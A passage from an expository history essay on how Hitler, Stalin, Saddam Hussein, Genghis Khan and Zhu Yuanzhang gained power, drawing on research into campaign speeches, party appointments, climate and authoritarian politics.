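| July 1932 | +19.3 | −2.3 |
| November 1932 | −4.9 | +0.2 |
| March 1933 | +11.1 | +0.5 |

Only the April and July 1932 effects are statistically distinguishable from zero, and the July effect is negative. The matching may have missed some difference between the counties, since it is hard to see why a visit would have cost him so many votes. The middle column is more informative. It shows that the Nazi vote rose by 19 points in matched counties that Hitler did not visit, so a visit can't have been necessary for a gain that large.

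The estimates are too imprecise to rule out every useful effect. The margin of error for 1930 is about 2.4 points either way. Selb and Munzert also used municipal data for that election and found a gain of 2.4 points within 5 kilometres of a speech, but the evidence was weak and the gain disappeared at greater distances. The April 1932 result depends on only 52 counties, half of which Hitler visited.

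The method also has a more basic limit. If Hitler's fame as a speaker had raised the Nazi vote by ten points in every county, visited and unvisited counties would have gained equally, and the estimated effect would be zero. Selb and Munzert think that little of his influence spread through the press, because most newspapers were hostile and few people read the party's own. But the matched counties still had branches of a party that Hitler's speeches had built in the early 1920s. The study therefore measures what one more visit added to everything the party was already doing, not what would have happened if Hitler had been a poor speaker.

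Speeches could also have brought in money and members rather than votes. Selb and Munzert could not test whether they raised money, and the surviving membership samples were too small to show whether people joined just after a speech. Over the longer periods between elections, party membership changed no differently in counties Hitler visited than in those he did not.

### Radio and bowling clubs

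Radio can carry a speech from one hall to a whole region. *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) used radio signal strength to compare areas with better and worse reception. Before 1933 the government controlled radio and largely kept the Nazis off it. After the government introduced political news that favoured its own side, the Nazi vote grew more slowly in areas with access to radio. Once Hitler was chancellor, the same stations broadcast Nazi propaganda during the campaign for the March 1933 election, and the Nazi vote grew faster in those areas.

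Signal strength depends largely on transmitters and terrain, which voters did not choose, so this is better evidence than a comparison of people who listened with people who didn't. But the estimates are valid only if areas with good reception did not differ in other ways that affected the Nazi vote. They also reflect the effect of access to radio rather than of any particular speech. If they are right, radio helped whoever controlled it, and Hitler controlled it only after he took office.

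The party also grew through personal contact. *Bowling for Fascism* (Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth, 2017) compared the number of clubs and associations in 229 German towns and cities, including choirs, bowling clubs and animal breeders' societies, with how quickly people joined the Nazi Party. In towns with one standard deviation more clubs for their size, people joined at least 15% faster, and membership in turn predicted votes. The party had built an extensive organisation before its big election victories.

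A likely explanation is that a Nazi in a choir could recruit people who already knew and trusted him, much as members of Aum Shinrikyo recruited their friends. But the study can't rule out that sociable towns differed in other ways. Clubs also weren't enough by themselves, because Satyanath and colleagues found no link between clubs and joining the Nazi Party in German states with more stable governments.

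### Persuading people who already agree

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much harder to fool than most writers on propaganda assume. They compare what they hear with what they already believe, want reasons for anything surprising, and consider whether the speaker deserves their trust. A speaker they don't know has little chance of changing their minds, so mass persuasion mostly succeeds when the audience is already inclined to agree. Following the historian Ian Kershaw, Mercier thinks Hitler gained support by voicing opinions that were already common. Even with total control of the media, the Nazis could not get most Germans to accept the killing of disabled people or to stay confident about the war after the defeat at Stalingrad.

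Early research on election campaigns supports him. Selb and Munzert recount how Paul Lazarsfeld, a refugee scholar who had seen Hitler's apparent influence, repeatedly interviewed voters in an Ohio county during the 1940 presidential campaign. He feared that campaigns could manipulate the public at will, but found that this one mainly activated leanings voters already had.

German election results fit the argument too. The Catholic parties won about 15% of the vote in 1928 and slightly more in July 1932. The combined share of the Social Democrats and Communists fell only from about 40% to 36%. But the two main liberal parties, whose supporters were less attached to them, fell from nearly 14% to about 2%. These totals don't show how individuals switched, but the Nazis clearly gained least at the expense of parties with loyal supporters. Adena and colleagues found something similar under the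 dictatorship. Antisemitic broadcasts increased hostility to Jews most where antisemitism had a long history, and reduced it where antisemitism had been historically weak.

However, a politician can gain great power without changing anyone's beliefs. Alfred Hugenberg led the German National People's Party, which appealed to many of the same nationalist and anti-democratic voters as Hitler. He owned newspapers, a news agency and the country's largest film company, and his party won 14% of the vote in 1928, five times as much as the Nazis. In July 1932 it won only 6%. Hugenberg was a dull speaker and many people associated him with the old elite, while Hitler had a young party that campaigned all year round. General Erich Ludendorff, a war hero who marched with Hitler in 1923, could appeal to the same voters' resentments, but he won only 1.1% of the vote as the Nazi candidate for president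 in 1925.

Mercier may therefore be right that speeches rarely convert opponents, but this does not settle whom people support when they are already looking for someone to follow. Oratory probably helped Hitler beat his rivals for the support of such people, but it could not create enough of them to give him a majority.

### Why conservatives gave him office after his vote fell

Under the German constitution, the president appointed the chancellor. Since 1930, chancellors had governed mainly through President Hindenburg's emergency decrees, because they had no majority in parliament. After the July 1932 election, Hitler, whose party was now the largest, demanded the chancellorship, but Hindenburg refused.

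In November the Nazi vote fell by two million. The party was short of money, and in December Gregor Strasser, who ran its organisation, resigned after arguing that Hitler should settle for a share of power. The voters had not given Hitler enough seats to form a government on his own. But the Nazis and Communists together still held just over half the seats in parliament, so no government could get a majority without one of them.

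The men around Hindenburg wanted to replace parliamentary democracy with an authoritarian government, but they had almost no popular support, which Hitler could supply. His losses made him seem easier to control and a deal more urgent, since his voters might go to the Communists if his party collapsed. Franz von Papen, a former chancellor, also wanted revenge on his successor, General Kurt von Schleicher, who had helped to push him out.

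Papen began secret talks with Hitler in early January 1933. Later that month Hitler gave 16 speeches in Lippe, a state with about 100,000 voters, and the Nazis won 39.5% of the vote there. This was less than they had won in Lippe in July 1932. An early study that Selb and Munzert cite found no sign that his speeches had made a difference. But Nazi newspapers presented the result as a comeback, which helped Hitler in the negotiations.

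Papen persuaded Hindenburg that a cabinet full of conservatives could contain Hitler. On 30 January Hindenburg made Hitler chancellor, with only two other Nazis in the cabinet and Papen as vice-chancellor. Papen told a worried friend that they had hired Hitler.

Papen scored 134 on the IQ test that the American psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave the leading defendants at the Nuremberg trials in 1945. Hjalmar Schacht, a banker who had urged Hindenburg to appoint Hitler, scored 143, the highest of the group. Hitler never took such a test, so we can't say whether he was cleverer than either of them. But their skill at test problems did not keep them from misjudging what he would do with the office.

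### From chancellor to dictator

The conservatives had relied on their majority in the cabinet, but some posts mattered more than others. Hermann Göring, one of the two other Nazis in the cabinet, took charge of Prussia's interior ministry, which gave him control of the police in a state where about three-fifths of Germans lived. He enrolled tens of thousands of Nazi stormtroopers and other nationalists as auxiliary policemen. Hitler also insisted on a new election, which he could now fight with the help of the police and the radio.

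On 27 February a fire destroyed the parliament building, and the police arrested a Dutch communist at the scene. The next day Hindenburg signed an emergency decree that suspended freedom of speech, assembly and the press and let the police hold people without trial. It also allowed the national government to take over the states. The police and stormtroopers arrested thousands of Communists. Even so, the Nazis won only 43.9% of the vote in the 5 March election and needed Hugenberg's party for a majority.

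Hitler then asked parliament for the Enabling Act, which would let his cabinet make laws without parliament, including laws that broke the constitution. The act needed a two-thirds majority. The Communist deputies were in prison or in hiding, and stormtroopers filled the building where parliament met. Hitler promised the Catholic Centre Party that he would respect the churches' rights, and it voted for the act, as did every other party present except the Social Democrats.

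By mid-July the Nazis were the only legal party. Hitler had promised his partners that the cabinet would stay the same whatever the election result, but Hugenberg had to resign in June. A year later Hitler had Schleicher and Strasser murdered, along with the leaders of his own stormtroopers, whom the army regarded as rivals. Papen was lucky to escape with a few days of house arrest.

Hindenburg died in August 1934, and Hitler took over his powers as head of state. Every soldier in Germany then swore an oath of unconditional obedience to Hitler by name, whereas in 1923 the army in Bavaria had refused to follow him.

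## Joseph Stalin: power through appointments

Joseph Stalin gained power before he became famous, as *Revolution and Politics in Russia* points out, whereas Hitler was famous for years before he held any office. In 1956 Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev, told a party congress that 99% of the people in the hall had known very little about Stalin before 1924. By 1924 Stalin had already been general secretary of the ruling Communist Party for nearly two years. He spoke Russian with a strong Georgian accent and rarely excited a crowd.

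### The offices that filled other offices

The Bolsheviks seized power in Russia in 1917 under Vladimir Lenin, renamed themselves the Communist Party and soon suppressed the other parties. Formally, the party's highest authority was a congress of delegates from across the country. The congress elected a Central Committee, which elected three smaller bodies. The Politburo decided policy, the Organisational Bureau (Orgburo) assigned people to jobs, and the Secretariat handled daily administration, including much of the Orgburo's paperwork.

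Few ambitious revolutionaries wanted to work in the Secretariat. The French communist Boris Souvarine wrote that its early heads had modestly filed documents and sent out circulars without encroaching on the Central Committee. In April 1922 the committee gave Stalin the new title of general secretary. *Appointment of Stalin as General Secretary*, from Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, describes the job as making administration more rational, supervising staffing and enforcing decisions. Stalin already sat on the Politburo and the Orgburo, so he became the only full member of all three bodies.

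One of the Secretariat's departments kept files on party members and sent them where the party needed them. It made more than 10,000 assignments in Stalin's first year. In 1923 the leaders drew up lists of important posts across the party and the state. Nobody could fill the roughly 3,500 posts on the main list without approval from the central party bodies. Local organisations still formally elected their own secretaries, but they seldom refused a candidate the centre recommended.

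### The circular flow of power

The historian Robert Daniels argued that this arrangement let the general secretary choose the people who would later vote on his own position. He called it a "circular flow of power", and it works as follows:

1. The general secretary influences who becomes party secretary in each province.
2. The provincial secretary influences who gets the local posts, and which delegates the province sends to the congress.
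3. The delegates elect the Central Committee, which includes many provincial secretaries.
4. The Central Committee elects the Politburo and keeps the general secretary in his job.

*Stalin as General Secretary* (Harris, 2009) summarises the usual account, in which Stalin gave provincial secretaries job security and they voted for him in return.

The general secretary would not have needed to control every appointment, because elections in several stages magnify a small majority. Suppose that party members form random groups of five, and each group sends one delegate who shares the majority's view. The delegates then form new groups of five and do the same. If a share *p* of the people at one stage support the opposition, its share at the next stage is

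10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

An opposition with 40% of the members gets 32% of the delegates after one stage, 19% after two and 5% after three. If it starts with 45%, it gets 20% after three. So if the members were evenly split, a secretary who could win over one in twenty of them would have a four-to-one majority of the delegates after three stages.

Something like this happened to Leon Trotsky's supporters in the winter of 1923–24. Timofei Sapronov, one of the opposition's leaders, complained that it had won 36% of the vote at district conferences in Moscow but only 18% at the provincial conference above them. At the national conference in January 1924, only three of the 128 voting delegates supported it. Sapronov blamed manipulation by officials, but the opposition's share would have fallen somewhat at each stage even if the officials had been honest.

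### Lenin's letter and Stalin's allies

Lenin had his first stroke in May 1922, less than two months after Stalin became general secretary. In December he dictated a letter about the party's other leaders, warning that Stalin had gathered enormous power and might not use it carefully. In January 1923 he added that Stalin was too rude and that the party should find a way to remove him as general secretary. Another stroke in March left Lenin unable to speak, and he died in January 1924.

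Lenin's widow gave the letter to the Central Committee that May, just before a congress. Grigory Zinoviev, who ran the party in Leningrad, and Lev Kamenev, who led the Moscow city government, were then Stalin's allies. They feared him less than they feared Trotsky, who had created the Red Army and looked like the obvious successor. They argued that Lenin's fears had proved groundless, and the committee agreed to have the letter read to separate groups of delegates instead of debating it in the full congress. Stalin offered to resign. He later said that everyone on the committee, including Trotsky, voted to keep him.

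Trotsky lost control of the army in January 1925, and the alliance against him soon broke up. Zinoviev and Kamenev challenged Stalin at the congress that December and lost by 559 votes to 65. Almost all of Zinoviev's Leningrad delegates supported him, which suggests that a local boss could choose his delegates. But he controlled only one city, and Stalin had the support of most of the others. Stalin's allies then went to Leningrad and replaced Zinoviev's officials.

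Stalin's main partner was now Nikolai Bukharin, who defended the policy of letting peasants farm for profit. Trotsky, Zinoviev and Kamenev joined forces in 1926, but it was too late, and the party expelled them at the end of 1927. Within weeks Stalin was sending officials to seize grain from the peasants. He had attacked the opposition for proposing far milder pressure on the countryside. Bukharin objected, and in 1928 he went secretly to Kamenev, whom he had just helped to defeat, and told him that Stalin changed his theories depending on whom he wanted to get rid of. Bukharin lost his Politburo seat in November 1929.

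Each group helped Stalin against the one before it. Zinoviev and Kamenev could have used Lenin's letter against him in 1924, when it would have done the most damage, but they wanted his help against Trotsky.

### Was Stalin a mediocrity?

Trotsky called Stalin the "outstanding mediocrity" of the party. Most biographers outside the Bolshevik movement accepted this and treated the young Stalin as a nonentity, according to The New York Review of Books. Stephen Kotkin's *Stalin: Paradoxes of Power* (2014) rejects this view. It describes Stalin as a self-taught strategist and "people person" with a huge appetite for work and few scruples, as quoted in a review extract on History News Network. Robert Service had made a similar case in 2005, according to Australian Book Review.

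Trotsky and Kotkin both wrote knowing that Stalin had won. Trotsky had lost to him and had reason to credit the party machine rather than Stalin himself, while a biographer who knows that Stalin became a dictator may mistake improvisation for strategy. Earlier judgements are more useful. Stalin was one of the best pupils at his church school and published poems as a teenager. In Meduza's *Bolshevik politics was warfare* (2023), the historian Ronald Suny says that Stalin's comrades before the revolution knew him as a good organiser and a manipulator, perhaps not to be trusted. Suny considers him a minor leader in those years, but Lenin noticed his abilities and promoted him.

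Lenin wrote his letter while the contest between Stalin and Trotsky was still open. He called both men outstanding, and described Trotsky as perhaps the most able man on the Central Committee, but too confident in himself. Trotsky was also a brilliant speaker and writer. He was not noticeably gentler than Stalin at that stage, having ordered executions and hostage-taking during the Civil War.

Trotsky was much worse at keeping allies. He had joined the Bolsheviks only in 1917, after years of public quarrels with Lenin, and many older members resented him. *The Bolshevik Party Transformed* (Harris, 2017) describes his behaviour in 1923. He was ill for much of the year and rarely attended the Politburo, so its members held meetings at his flat to settle their differences over economic policy. In early December they thought they had a compromise, but within days Trotsky began publishing articles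 in *Pravda*, the party newspaper, attacking how they ran the party. Stalin, who attended the meetings and read the reports, hardly needed to persuade the others that Trotsky was impossible to work with.

Kotkin told Princeton Alumni Weekly that Stalin showed "uncommon skill" in building his dictatorship, but that he was also lucky. Stalin, a cobbler's son, could come near power only after the First World War had destroyed the old order, and Lenin had a stroke just after Stalin took office. If Lenin had stayed healthy, he might well have moved Stalin to another job a year later.

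### Why local officials supported him

Harris doubts that Stalin packed the party with his own followers, and found very little evidence that he chose officials for their loyalty to him. The party grew from about 20,000 members in early 1917 to more than 500,000 by the mid-1920s, and many of the new members had little education. The Secretariat's records, which Harris read in the archives, describe staff who could barely cope and who assigned most people "completely blindly".

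Harris thinks provincial secretaries had their own reasons to oppose Trotsky. They were trying to govern ruined districts with hardly any money or trained staff, and feuds between local officials often stopped work altogether. The centre usually dealt with these feuds by transferring the people involved. Trotsky wanted to stop the centre from assigning officials and to have members elect every party committee. A secretary could expect this to cause more feuds, and might lose his job to a popular rival. The secretaries therefore already wanted the unity and discipline that Stalin called for.

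Earlier events support Harris. Before the congress of March 1921, Lenin and Trotsky disagreed about the trade unions, and all three of the party's secretaries sided with Trotsky. Lenin's proposals still won by 336 votes to 50, and all three secretaries lost their posts. Running the Secretariat was therefore not enough to control that congress. Lenin too had to fight to win elections of delegates, as Getty (2005) notes in *Stalin as Prime Minister*. The secretaries of 1921 did not yet have the lists of posts, so the comparison with Stalin isn't exact.

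Nikolai Uglanov's career supports the same conclusion. The leadership put him in charge of the Moscow party in 1924, and he helped Stalin defeat Zinoviev and Kamenev. But in 1928 he sided with Bukharin because they agreed about the peasants. Stalin had to remove him, and could do so because most other secretaries did not follow Uglanov.

Daniels's circle therefore seems partly right. Local secretaries did influence who went to the congress, and Stalin could reward or transfer them. The idea that they were his own loyal appointees is weaker. They supported him as long as he protected their positions, and this would have made him powerful even if he had chosen few of them himself.

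### Khrushchev and Beria

When Stalin died in March 1953, another contest began for control of the same system. Georgy Malenkov became prime minister and seemed to be the leading figure. Lavrenty Beria took charge of the police and the secret police, which had their own troops, prisons and files on everyone else. Khrushchev, as the senior party secretary, had the least impressive position of the three.

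Beria fell first. His colleagues feared what he could do to them, which made it easier for Khrushchev to unite them against him. In June 1953 they denounced him at a meeting in the Kremlin, and a group of army officers led by Marshal Georgy Zhukov came in and arrested him. Beria had thousands of armed men outside, but he had no warning, and nobody in the room took his side. A court sentenced him to death that December.

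Khrushchev then used the secretaryship much as Daniels describes. Siegelbaum, in *The Anti-Party Group*, says that Khrushchev built a large network of loyal clients through appointments and outmanoeuvred Malenkov by backing heavy industry and higher military spending, which important groups in the party wanted. In June 1957 the Presidium, as the Politburo was then called, voted seven to four to remove him. His opponents included the prime minister and most of Stalin's surviving lieutenants. Khrushchev replied that only the Central Committee could dismiss him. Zhukov supplied military aircraft to bring its members to Moscow from the provinces, and they backed Khrushchev. A CIA memorandum, *The Khrushchev Purge*, called the body a "Khrushchev-packed Central Committee".

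Khrushchev later limited how long officials could stay in their posts and split the provincial party organisations in two, which halved many secretaries' authority. In October 1964 the Presidium turned against him again, and this time the Central Committee accepted his removal. Leonid Brezhnev, whose career Khrushchev had promoted, replaced him and promised officials stability. As Harris's account would predict, the provincial secretaries dropped a leader who threatened their jobs, even though he had appointed many of them.

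### Saddam Hussein's route through the security services

Saddam Hussein's rise in Iraq shows that the secret police can be a base for winning power, despite Beria's defeat. Saddam came from a poor family near Tikrit and joined the Ba'ath Party, a small Arab nationalist movement, in the 1950s. He took part in a failed attempt to kill Iraq's prime minister in 1959, fled abroad and later built up the party's internal security organisation. When the Ba'athists seized power in 1968, his older relative Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr became president, and Saddam, at 31, became his deputy in all but name.

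For the next eleven years Saddam put relatives and men from Tikrit into the security agencies. He and al-Bakr, who had the army's respect as Saddam did not, first removed the army officers who had made the coup possible, one or two at a time, often by sending them abroad as ambassadors. Beria, by contrast, had lost his protector when Stalin died, and he faced all his rivals at once within four months.

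Nadhim Kzar, another ruthless Ba'athist, ran one of the security agencies under Saddam, but controlling it did not help him. In 1973 he planned to kill President al-Bakr at Baghdad airport, but the plot failed because al-Bakr's plane was late. Kzar was caught as he fled towards Iran, and the government executed him.

Al-Bakr gave up the presidency in July 1979, almost certainly under pressure. Days later Saddam called the party's leaders to a hall, said he had discovered a plot and had dozens of names read out. Guards led the men away one by one while the others shouted their loyalty. Saddam made surviving party officials join the firing squads so that they shared responsibility for the killings.

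### How a leader escapes his allies

The political scientist Milan Svolik explains in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) how a leader can start as first among equals and end up beyond anyone's control. A new dictator depends on allies such as generals and party bosses. No court can make him keep his promises to them, so their only real protection is the threat to overthrow him. Svolik calls this contested autocracy. An established autocrat has so much power that the threat no longer works.

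The threat is weak because rebellion is risky. Suppose an ally's share of power is worth 100 to him, and the leader takes 10 of it. A rebellion has an 80% chance of restoring the full share, but the ally loses everything if it fails. Rebelling is worth 80 on average and giving way is worth 90, so he gives way. That makes the leader stronger and lowers the chance of a successful rebellion to, say, 70%. If the leader then takes another 10, the ally compares 70 with 80 and gives way again. If the leader eventually takes everything, the ally would have done better to rebel at the start, but each time he can hope the leader will stop there.

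Secrecy also helps the leader. Svolik argues that committees that meet regularly under fixed rules help allies notice a grab for power and see whether the leader is keeping to their agreement. The Politburo might have done this for Stalin's colleagues, but Getty describes how it fell into disuse during the 1930s.

Stalin then killed most of the people who could have voted him out. Khrushchev said in 1956 that the secret police had arrested and shot 98 of the 139 full and candidate members of the Central Committee elected in 1934, mostly in 1937 and 1938. Zinoviev, Kamenev, Bukharin and Uglanov all died in these purges, and one of Stalin's agents murdered Trotsky in Mexico in 1940.

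Few dictators get this far. Svolik collected data on 316 who lost office unconstitutionally between 1946 and 2008, and could establish how 303 of them were removed. People inside the regime removed 205, or 68%. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure for democracy. Assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16. The data leave out leaders who died naturally in office or left according to the rules, so the 68% doesn't apply to all dictators. But among those who were forced out, removal by insiders, as happened to Khrushchev, was much more common than removal by a foreign power, as happened to Saddam in the American invasion of 2003.

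Svolik expects a few leaders to become established autocrats even though the odds are against each of them, so Stalin's string of victories is less impressive than it looks. Stalin won three struggles, against Trotsky, then Zinoviev and Kamenev, then Bukharin. If 100 party leaders each faced three such struggles and every one were a coin toss, about 12 would win all three without being any better at politics than the rest. If greater skill raised each leader's chance to 70% per struggle, about 34 would. An advantage that looks modest in a single struggle therefore nearly triples a leader's chance of winning all three, and increases it further if each victory makes the next one easier.

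## Genghis Khan and Zhu Yuanzhang: from outcast to founder of an empire

Stalin took over a party that already governed Russia. Genghis Khan and Zhu Yuanzhang, the founder of China's Ming dynasty, started much further from power. Genghis Khan, then called Temüjin, was about eight when his clan abandoned his family on the Mongolian steppe, and Zhu was begging for food at 16. Temüjin ruled all the tribes of the steppe by his mid-forties, and Zhu became emperor of China at 39.

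### How Temüjin gained followers

Temüjin's father, Yesügei, was a chieftain. Around 1170 a band of Tatars, an enemy people, poisoned him, and most of his followers left for another clan. His widow fed the children on roots, fish and small game. Temüjin and a younger brother later killed their older half-brother, who had a rival claim to lead the family.

Temüjin's family was poor, but its descent gave him connections that a shepherd's son with the same abilities would not have had. A chieftain from a prestigious tribe kept a promise he had made to Yesügei and let Temüjin marry his daughter, Börte. Her mother brought a valuable sable cloak as a gift, and Temüjin gave it to Toghrul, khan of the powerful Kereit tribe, who had been Yesügei's sworn brother. Toghrul distrusted many of his own followers and wanted new ones, so he took Temüjin under his protection.

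With a patron, Temüjin could attract companions, men who left their own clans to serve a leader of their choice. When about 300 raiders carried off Börte, he got help from Toghrul and from Jamukha, a childhood friend who now led a tribe. Their armies did most of the fighting, but the victory raised Temüjin's standing. He and Jamukha camped together for a year and a half and then separated. The major tribal rulers stayed with Jamukha, while 41 lesser leaders and many commoners chose Temüjin, who was known for his generosity. Engelsberg Ideas' *Geopolitics and the Mongol Empire* attributes some of his reputation to dividing plunder fairly instead of demanding more for himself. Fair division mattered most to people who got little under the old arrangements.

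In about 1187 Jamukha defeated Temüjin in battle. He probably spent much of the next decade serving the Jin dynasty, which ruled northern China. Meanwhile Jamukha, who allegedly boiled 70 prisoners alive, lost some of his supporters to Temüjin. In 1196 Temüjin joined a Jin campaign against the Tatars and helped Toghrul recover his throne, after which he was Toghrul's equal in all but name.

From then on, Temüjin gained power mainly by absorbing the people he defeated. He beat a hostile clan and then, in 1202, the Tatars. Both times he executed the leaders and took the remaining warriors into his own army. One of these warriors, Jebe, admitted to killing Temüjin's horse in battle and became one of the best Mongol generals. Each victory therefore supplied men for the next campaign, whereas a raider who only took the horses would have had to fight the same enemy again.

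Temüjin also promoted commoners, which alarmed the steppe aristocracy. Jamukha used this to turn Toghrul against Temüjin. In 1203 Toghrul planned an ambush, and although two herdsmen overheard the plan and warned Temüjin, he lost the battle that followed. He retreated to Baljuna with a small group from nine different tribes, including Christians, Muslims and Buddhists, who swore loyalty to him and to each other. That autumn he gathered enough men to surprise the Kereit and defeat them in three days of fighting. In 1204 he beat the Naimans, the last large tribe that opposed him. Jamukha's companions then handed Jamukha over, and Temüjin executed them for betraying their leader.

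An assembly in 1206 gave Temüjin the title Genghis Khan. He reorganised the population into 95 units, each of which had to supply about 1,000 soldiers. The commanders included several sons of blacksmiths and the two herdsmen who had warned him. He scattered the warriors of defeated tribes among different units, so a discontented chief no longer had a tribe to lead in revolt. A few trusted allies kept their own people together. He also enlarged his bodyguard from 1,150 men to 10,000, all of them sons or brothers of commanders. The bodyguard trained future officers, and its members were hostages for their relatives' good behaviour.

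### How far to trust the *Secret History*

Nearly everything historians know about Temüjin's youth comes from two Mongolian works. One is the *Secret History of the Mongols*, which an anonymous author wrote after Temüjin's death. The other is a lost official chronicle that later Chinese and Persian historians used.

Most historians now trust the *Secret History* more than the scholar Arthur Waley did. He thought it was literature with no value as history. One reason for their trust is that it includes stories a flatterer would have left out, such as the murder of the half-brother, Temüjin's fear of dogs, and doubts about whether he was the father of Börte's eldest son. The Persian historian Rashid al-Din, who worked for one of Genghis's descendants, removed those doubts and turned the defeat of about 1187 into a victory.

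But the *Secret History* leaves out the years in Jin service, which we know about from a Chinese envoy who visited the Mongols in 1221. It also omits the oath at Baljuna, probably because most of the men there were not Mongols. Its dates are unreliable, but the general sequence of patrons, defeats and victories is fairly safe, since several sources support it. Stories in which strangers meet the young Temüjin and at once risk their lives for him are weaker evidence, because the author knew what he became and wanted to show his charisma.

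### Drought, then fifteen wet years

The steppe was already in turmoil when Temüjin began to gather followers, and the weather may have made it worse. *Pluvials, droughts, the Mongol Empire, and modern Mongolia* (Pederson, Hessl and colleagues, 2014) estimates yearly moisture over 1,112 years from the growth rings of 107 living and dead pines on a lava flow in central Mongolia. Trees there are short of water, so they grow more in wet years. Over the period covered by modern weather records, the rings accounted for 56% of the variation in moisture.

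Pederson and colleagues found a severe drought from 1180 to 1190, while Temüjin and Jamukha were at war. From 1211 to 1225, every year was at least as wet as the long-term average, and no other wet spell in the record was as persistent. They propose that the drought worsened existing feuds and helped to destroy the old hierarchy. The later rain would have produced more grass, and therefore more horses and livestock, which would have let the Mongols keep large armies together.

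The wet years began five years after the assembly of 1206, so they could have helped Genghis conquer his neighbours but not unite the steppe. The drought affected Toghrul and Jamukha too, so it may explain why the old order failed but not why Temüjin replaced it. No comparable Mongol empire followed a longer drought from 1115 to 1139. In Scientific American's *Reign Check*, Amy Hessl, who led the study with Neil Pederson, called Genghis himself "really key", and the team does not claim that climate was the main cause.

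Other climate research doesn't settle the matter. Struck, Bliedtner and colleagues (2022), in *Central Mongolian lake sediments reveal new insights on climate change*, argue that moist periods favoured steppe empires over the past 4,000 years. But their two methods of dating the lake mud differ by up to 246 years, so they can't match a wet decade to Genghis's career. They also point out that states both rose and fell during the humid centuries. *Drought facilitated the westward expansion of the Mongol Empire in the 1230s* uses tree rings from eastern Europe to link a drought there to conquests after Genghis's death. Researchers can easily find a climatic cause afterwards if drought in Mongolia, rain in Mongolia and drought elsewhere can all count as help.

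A simulation by Shultz and Costopoulos (2019), in *Modeling environmental variability and network formation among pastoral nomadic households*, suggests how good pasture could concentrate power. It works as follows:

1. A hundred households start with 60 animals each, and herds grow by 10% a year until the land can feed no more.
2. Random disasters halve a household's herd.
3. A household that falls below 60 animals looks for a patron with more than 800, who gives it 60 animals and gains a client.

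On the richest land in the model, the largest patron ended up with 80 to 90% of the households as clients. Every household follows the same rules, so luck alone decides which one becomes the largest patron. The model leaves out the fighting between real patrons, but it illustrates how conditions can make a dominant leader likely without favouring any particular candidate.

### From begging monk to emperor

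Zhu Yuanzhang's ancestry gave him no advantage. His parents were poor tenant farmers in eastern China, which the Mongol Yuan dynasty then ruled. In 1344, drought, locusts and an epidemic killed most of his family. He entered a Buddhist monastery as a novice, but it soon ran short of food and sent him out to beg. He returned to the monastery about three years later and learned to read.

By then the government was losing control. The Yellow River had flooded repeatedly, and in 1351 officials conscripted about 150,000 labourers to change its course. A religious movement that expected a new age recruited angry labourers and started the Red Turban Rebellion. In 1352 Zhu joined a local rebel band under Guo Zixing, a fortune-teller's son who had used family money to hire soldiers. Tang He, a man from Zhu's village, was already serving in it.

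Guo made Zhu one of his guards and then married his foster daughter to him. The marriage gave Zhu a place among the leaders, just as Temüjin's descent had given him one. Guo's fellow commanders quarrelled constantly, and when one faction locked Guo up, Zhu helped free him. In 1353 Zhu recruited about 700 men near his home village, which gave him followers of his own. He then went south with a few of them and took over a local militia of about 20,000.

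Guo died in 1355. His eldest surviving son and his brother-in-law outranked Zhu, but both died that autumn in a failed attack on Nanjing, after an ally betrayed them. It is unclear whether Zhu saw the betrayal coming. Zhu took command and captured Nanjing the next year.

Many rebel bands lived by plunder, which ruined the land they held. Zhu tried to stop his troops from looting and recruited educated men to collect taxes and keep records. Li Shanchang organised his supplies. With regular taxes and grain, Zhu could keep an army in the field for longer. Liu Ji, who joined in 1360, had passed the highest civil service examination and worked for the Yuan. Liu would almost certainly have beaten Zhu in any written test, but he became Zhu's adviser rather than his rival.

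Zhu's strongest rival was Chen Youliang, who controlled the middle Yangtze and had a much larger fleet. In 1360 one of Zhu's officers, an old friend of Chen's, pretended to change sides and lured Chen into an ambush near Nanjing. Chen returned in 1363. Chroniclers put his force at 600,000, probably an exaggeration, against about 200,000 under Zhu. Chen first spent 85 days besieging a city that Zhu's nephew held. When the fleets met on Lake Poyang, Zhu's ship ran aground and he barely escaped. His men then sent burning boats into Chen's tightly packed ships with the wind behind them. Weeks later an arrow killed Chen as he tried to break out. Zhang Shicheng, who ruled the rich country around Suzhou, did not attack Nanjing while Zhu was away, though he could have.

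Zhu captured Zhang in 1367 and declared himself emperor in January 1368. His army took the Yuan capital, now Beijing, that September.

### Rivals with better starts

The table lists some of the people who were ahead of the two founders at some point.

| Rival | Early advantage | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Toghrul | Ruled central Mongolia and was Temüjin's patron | Lost to Temüjin in 1203 and died in flight |
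| Jamukha | Led a tribe and had the support of most major rulers | His companions betrayed him after 1204 |
| Xu Shouhui | Claimed the title of emperor in 1351, before Zhu was even a rebel | Chen had him murdered in 1360 |
| Han Lin'er | Nominal emperor of many Red Turbans, including Zhu | Died in 1367 in the custody of Zhu's men |
| Chen Youliang | Had the largest fleet and army | Died in battle in 1363 |
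| Zhang Shicheng | Held some of China's richest farmland | Lost his capital in 1367 and died a prisoner |

Ruthlessness did not set the winners apart from their rivals. Temüjin killed his half-brother and Zhu probably had Han Lin'er drowned, but Chen murdered his own emperor and Jamukha had a worse reputation for cruelty than Temüjin. Low birth and charisma were not unusual either. Xu had been a cloth seller, Zhang a salt smuggler, and Chen was a fisherman's son.

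The two founders seem to have been better than most at keeping other leaders' followers after defeating them. Both also spent years as subordinates. Jamukha accepted the title of "khan of the tribes" in 1201, when he led only a loose alliance, while Temüjin was still nominally Toghrul's vassal. Zhu acknowledged Han Lin'er as his emperor for more than a decade, and Han's forces in the north absorbed Yuan attacks that might otherwise have reached Nanjing. But this patience may have come as much from weakness as from foresight, since leaders with few troops have good reason not to claim the title of emperor.

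Genghis and Zhu treated their allies differently once they had won. Genghis kept most of his early companions in high command. Zhu's purges, which began in 1380, killed tens of thousands of people, including Li Shanchang. Tang He gave up his command and died of natural causes.

None of these men could have gained much power if the old order had been secure. In a well-run empire, a capable novice monk like Zhu might have risen no higher than abbot. When the government could no longer protect people or punish rebels, holding office was worth much less, and anyone who could feed and protect armed men could compete for power. A similar weakening of the government helped Hong Xiuquan five centuries later.

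### Why two winners can't give the odds

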